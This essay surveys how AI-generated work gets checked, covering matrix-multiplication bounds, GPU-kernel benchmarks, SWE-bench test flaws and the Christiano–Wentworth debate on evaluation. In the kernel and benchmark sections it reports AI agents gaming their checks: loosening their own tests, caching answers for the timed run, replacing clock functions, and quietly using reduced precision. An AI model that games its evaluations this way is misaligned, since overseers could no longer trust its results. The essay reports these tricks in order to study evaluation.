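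For 3 by 3 matrices, the best known method takes 23 multiplications, and the lower bound had been 19 since 2003. Wang's program raised the lower bound to 20 for the same arithmetic. The search took about 40 minutes on a laptop, but checking the certificate takes seconds, and another researcher confirmed the certificate with a checker written from scratch. *A Lower Bound of 21 for 3×3 Matrix Multiplication over F₂* (Wang, 2026) has since raised the bound to 21. The program can't yet handle 4 by 4 matrices because there are too many cases.

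A proof of optimality can come long after the method. In 1971, John Hopcroft and Leslie Kerr published a way to multiply a 3 by 2 matrix by a 2 by 5 matrix with 25 multiplications. *A lower bound for ⟨3,2,m⟩ matrix multiplication* (2026) proves that no method of this kind can use fewer.

The number of multiplications is also only one measure of how much computation a method needs. To multiply large matrices, a program splits them into blocks and applies the method repeatedly, which requires many additions as well. *Fast matrix multiplication via recursive ⟨4×4×4:48⟩ algorithms into practice* (Dumas, Pernet and colleagues, 2026) compares the total number of operations for matrices with n rows. The total is roughly a constant times n^2.7925 for the new method and a constant times n^2.8074 for Strassen's. The new method has the smaller exponent but a larger constant.

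| Version of the 48-multiplication method | Its constant | Constant for Strassen's method | Rows needed before the new method wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| First rational version, 2025 | 10.84 | 5.73 | more than 10¹⁸ |
| October 2026 version | 7.38 | 5.73 | about 24 million |
| Both methods with their data converted to a more convenient form | 5.67 | 5 | about 4,500 |

The last column follows from the constants and exponents and ignores smaller terms, such as the operations needed to convert the data. No computer could store a matrix with 10¹⁸ rows. If the specification had been to minimize total operations, the 2025 version would have been worse than Strassen's method for every matrix anyone could use.

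### GPU programs that pass their tests

Language models now write many of the small programs that run on graphics processors (GPUs) and do the heavy arithmetic in AI systems. Engineers call these programs kernels, but they are unrelated to Lean's kernel. An overseer wants them to be correct and fast.

KernelBench is a widely used benchmark with 250 tasks in its three main levels. In each task, the model gets a reference program written with the PyTorch library and must write a GPU program that does the same job. KernelBench runs both programs on a few random inputs and accepts the new one if the outputs agree within a tolerance. It reports the share of programs that are correct and at least a chosen number of times faster than PyTorch.

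Martínez and Sorensen (2026), in *The Next Frontier for AI-Generated Kernels*, found that plainly wrong programs can pass these tests. One task is softmax, which turns a row of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1. The test uses rows of 393,216 numbers between 0 and 1, so no share is above 0.000007, but it allows errors of up to 0.0001. A program that wrote zero everywhere therefore passed, as did one that skipped half of the outputs and one that stored every output one place too far to the right.

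The tests also reject correct programs, so the checker is neither sound nor complete. A textbook program for multiplying a matrix by a vector failed with an error of 53.5. Its formula was right, but it added about a million terms from left to right, and the rounding errors accumulated. Adding the terms with a more careful method reduced the error to about 0.03.

More varied tests would catch the softmax errors, but not a program designed to misbehave on one input. If the trigger is a single 32-bit number in one position, a randomly chosen number has about a one in four billion chance of matching it.

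Martínez and Sorensen therefore used Kuiper, a system in which a program must come with a proof that it is correct for every input. Coding agents based on Claude, under human supervision, wrote verified programs for all 100 of KernelBench's simplest tasks. For 14 of them, the proof shows that the output is exactly right. For the other 86, it shows only that the program uses the right formula, with no limit on rounding errors, so the left-to-right program with an error of 53.5 would meet the same standard.

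People still had to review the work. Early on, the agents handed in programs that just called PyTorch, and they wrote their own tests with looser tolerances. Most of the verified programs are slower than they could be, because the proofs don't cover speed.

### Speed limits set by the hardware

A program that runs ten times faster than PyTorch may still be far from the fastest possible. To measure the remaining gap, Lin, Modi and colleagues (2026), in *SOL-ExecBench*, calculate a lower bound on the run time for each of 235 tasks from real AI models. A GPU can do only so many operations per second and move only so much data per second, so

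lower bound = the larger of (operations ÷ peak operations per second) and (bytes moved ÷ peak bytes per second).

One task has to move about 126 megabytes, which takes about 0.016 milliseconds at the chip's peak of 8 terabytes per second. The arithmetic takes longer, 0.06 milliseconds at peak speed, so it sets the lower bound on the task's running time.

The benchmark scores a program by comparing how far it and a baseline program are from the bound:

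score = (baseline time − bound) / ((program time − bound) + (baseline time − bound)).

If the bound is 50 and the baseline takes 100, a program that takes 75 scores 50/(25 + 50), or 0.67. A program that matches the baseline scores 0.5, and one that reaches the bound scores 1. With the PyTorch programs as the baseline, the AI agents' solutions had a median score of 0.732. A program with that score has closed about 63% of the gap between the baseline and the bound.

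A program's speed relative to PyTorch revealed almost nothing about how close it was to the bound. Some programs ran ten times faster than PyTorch and still took more than ten times as long as the bound. PyTorch's own distance from the bound varies widely. *SOLAR* (2026), which describes the tool that calculates the bounds, reports that on KernelBench PyTorch takes an average of 4.3 times as long as the bound for single operations and 54.6 times as long for complete models.

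But the bound is less secure than those in the section on solvers. It can be too low, because a real chip may slow down to limit heat or power use. It can also be too high, because the tool uses the size of the data but not the values, and so doesn't account for shortcuts such as skipping repeated data. The tool also counts the operations in the reference program, and a program using Strassen's method would do fewer multiplications. The bound therefore applies to one way of doing the calculation, whereas a proof of optimality would have to cover every program. If a program beats the bound, Lin and colleagues check both the bound and the program for problems.

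Cheating is a common reason for suspiciously fast programs. Lin and colleagues rejected 589 submissions, or 14.5% of the total. Some agents saved the answer during the correctness check and returned the saved copy during the timed run. Others replaced the function that reads the clock or moved the work to a part of the GPU that the timer didn't cover. The most common trick was calculating with less precision than the task required. Lin and colleagues added a defence for each trick they found, including a language model that reads the code, but they expect new tricks. People review every program before it can become a new baseline.

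### Software tests that fail in both directions

Larger software often has no reference program to compare with. SWE-bench Verified, the best-known benchmark of this kind, contains 500 problems from open-source projects. A model receives a problem description and the project's code, then writes a patch (a set of changes) to fix the problem. Hidden tests based on the original human fix then check the patch.

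In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 of these problems that models often failed to solve. At least 59.4% of them had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions. Some tests required details that the description never mentioned. For example, if a test calls a new function by the name the original programmer chose, a working patch that uses another name will fail.

The flawed problems make up at least 16% of the full set, so a perfect programmer could score well below 100%, and a very high score might even be a bad sign. OpenAI also found that frontier models had been trained on some of the problems, so a model that uses the unmentioned name may be reproducing the original fix. A second OpenAI audit in 2026 found broken tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark that was meant to avoid these issues.

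METR, a research organization that measures what AI systems can do, has studied the opposite error. In 2025, it gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. The model passed the tests on 38% of them, but none of the passing patches was ready to merge into the project as it stood. Problems included missing tests, missing documentation and poor code quality. In a larger study published in March 2026, open-source maintainers reviewed AI patches that had passed SWE-bench Verified's tests. They would have rejected about half, even after METR adjusted for the fact that maintainers also reject some human patches.

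The OpenAI audit suggests that benchmark scores are too low for models that solve problems in unexpected ways, and METR's studies suggest that they are too high as a measure of useful work. These errors don't cancel out, and the size of each depends on what counts as a right answer. People have to decide that before they can apply the acceptance formula from the section on fallible checkers. For example, most of METR's rejected patches may be right if a patch only has to fix the bug, but they are not if someone has to maintain the code for years.

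The choice of how to score cheating can matter even more. METR summarizes a model's ability by its time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026, it estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon at 11.3 hours if runs in which the model cheated counted as failures, and at over 270 hours if they counted as successes. METR considers any estimate above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, including the higher figure here.

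If tests can't establish whether a patch is good, someone has to read it. A July 2026 paper by He and co-authors identifies human review as the bottleneck. Suppose an agent writes a patch every ten minutes and a careful review takes half an hour. In six hours, the agent produces 36 patches and one reviewer checks 12, so a faster agent would only lengthen the queue. The overseer can hire more reviewers, review less carefully, or have another model do some of the reviewing, in which case that model's mistakes also matter.

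### Wei's criteria for tasks that are easy to check

The AI researcher Jason Wei argues in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* that the easier a task's results are to check, the easier it is to train an AI system to do the task. He predicts that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to check, and he considers AlphaEvolve perhaps the best public example. The table compares his five criteria with the evidence above.

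| Wei's criterion | 48-multiplication method | GPU programs | Patches for real software |
|---|---|---|---|
| People agree on what a good solution is | yes | mostly, except on rounding errors | only partly |
| Checking takes seconds | yes | yes, for tests | tests can be quick, but review is slow |
| Many solutions can be checked at once | yes | yes, for tests | limited by the number of reviewers |
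| The verdict closely tracks quality | yes | no, tests err both ways | no, tests err both ways |
| Solutions are easy to rank | yes, by multiplications | yes, by run time | no |

Models have made rapid progress on tasks with automatic tests, as Wei would expect. Most frontier models now pass most of KernelBench. But training and search improve whatever the checker measures, and on the softmax task a program that writes only zeros fully passes the correctness check.

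Wei suggests that people can make a task easier to check by preparing in advance, for example by writing test cases with ample coverage. This works, but the preparation can be a large part of the job. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of experts who used AlphaEvolve, found that the experts spent many months discovering the hidden constraints needed to steer the system towards valid solutions. Although the evaluator could score each solution automatically, they had to work out which criteria it should use.

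Some of Wei's examples are also harder to check than he suggests. He says that a layperson can quickly verify whether a website like Instagram is working properly. A visitor can see that photos load, but not whether the site protects passwords or whether another programmer could maintain its code. Another of his examples is finding the smallest hexagon that can hold 11 hexagons of side 1. Checking that the 11 hexagons fit and measuring the outer one is easy. But as with the 48 multiplications, comparing two solutions doesn't show that the better one is the best possible.

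### Christiano and Wentworth on work without a full specification

Paul Christiano, one of the researchers who proposed debate, thinks that evaluating work is usually easier than producing it, even when nobody can write down exactly what makes it good. Most people couldn't design a chair or a computer, but they can tell whether the chair is comfortable or the computer works. They rely on this whenever they buy something they couldn't make. Experts rely on it in their own fields too, as in cryptography, where recognizing an attack on a cipher is easier than inventing one.

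A sceptic can reply that cryptographers first had to learn how to recognize a good cipher. Much of the work behind AES, the standard modern cipher, went into discovering the kinds of attack it would have to withstand. One participant in the debate guesses that designing AES took only about a tenth as much effort as discovering those attacks. Even now, nobody can prove that AES is secure. AlphaEvolve's users similarly spent months on their evaluators, although checking the matrix method needed only centuries-old algebra.

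In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), John Wentworth argues mainly from ordinary products. He claims that if he picked an object in his house at random and researched it thoroughly, he would usually find flaws that he hadn't noticed and would gladly have paid to avoid. Buyers don't notice such flaws, so companies have little reason to fix them. One of his examples is a desk and screen that put the neck at an awkward angle. The owner adjusts without thinking, and when the neck hurts later, the cause isn't obvious. Wentworth expects similar unnoticed flaws when AI systems do research for people who don't know what to look for.

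Several readers object that this answers a claim Christiano didn't make. "Easier than producing it" doesn't mean "easy", and a chair with a hidden flaw may still be far better than one the buyer could build. One of them says Christiano himself regards judging job candidates as hard. Another reader points out that choosing the best fridge isn't a problem in the complexity-theory sense. The buyer has enough computing power but no procedure for scoring a fridge, so theorems about checking and finding don't apply.

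Wentworth answers that some flaws matter more than others. If an AI system needs a certain property to be safe and nobody can check for it, being able to check a hundred other properties doesn't solve the problem. This argument is strong for safety, where one missed flaw could be disastrous, but much weaker for a delivery company, which can accept a plan that is good in most respects.

The defenders' best reply is that a buyer doesn't have to find the flaws alone, because critics look for them and people discover others when they use the product. The record of AI software partly supports this. Martínez and Sorensen found incorrect softmax programs that KernelBench had accepted, and anyone can confirm the errors by running the programs on a smaller matrix. Maintainers found faults in patches that had passed every test. In each case, recognizing the flaw took much less work than writing a good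 program.

Critics can be slow to find flaws. OpenAI had people screen the problems in SWE-bench Verified before releasing it in 2024, and developers used the benchmark to compare models for about a year and a half before an audit showed how many of its tests were flawed. Other flaws may remain undetected. Lin and colleagues rejected 589 submissions, but they don't know how many tricks they missed.

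A programmer learns within minutes whether a patch breaks the tests, but maintainers may need years to find out whether it made the project harder to change. One engineer in the discussion lists products whose problems became clear only after companies had built and sold them, including supersonic airliners and hydrogenated vegetable oil. Even a clear failure may not reveal who was at fault. Wentworth imagines a product that works only if 100 people do their parts correctly. If it fails, someone who made one small connector may never learn whether that part was to blame. An overseer who combines the work of 100 agents could have the same trouble tracing a failure to one agent.

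Nobody in the discussion had measured how common hidden flaws are. One reader who had researched pens in depth agreed with Wentworth, while another said that learning more about popular products mostly revealed clever design choices he had missed. Wentworth says his claim is very testable, but that testing it would take a lot of work because someone would have to research many different products in depth.
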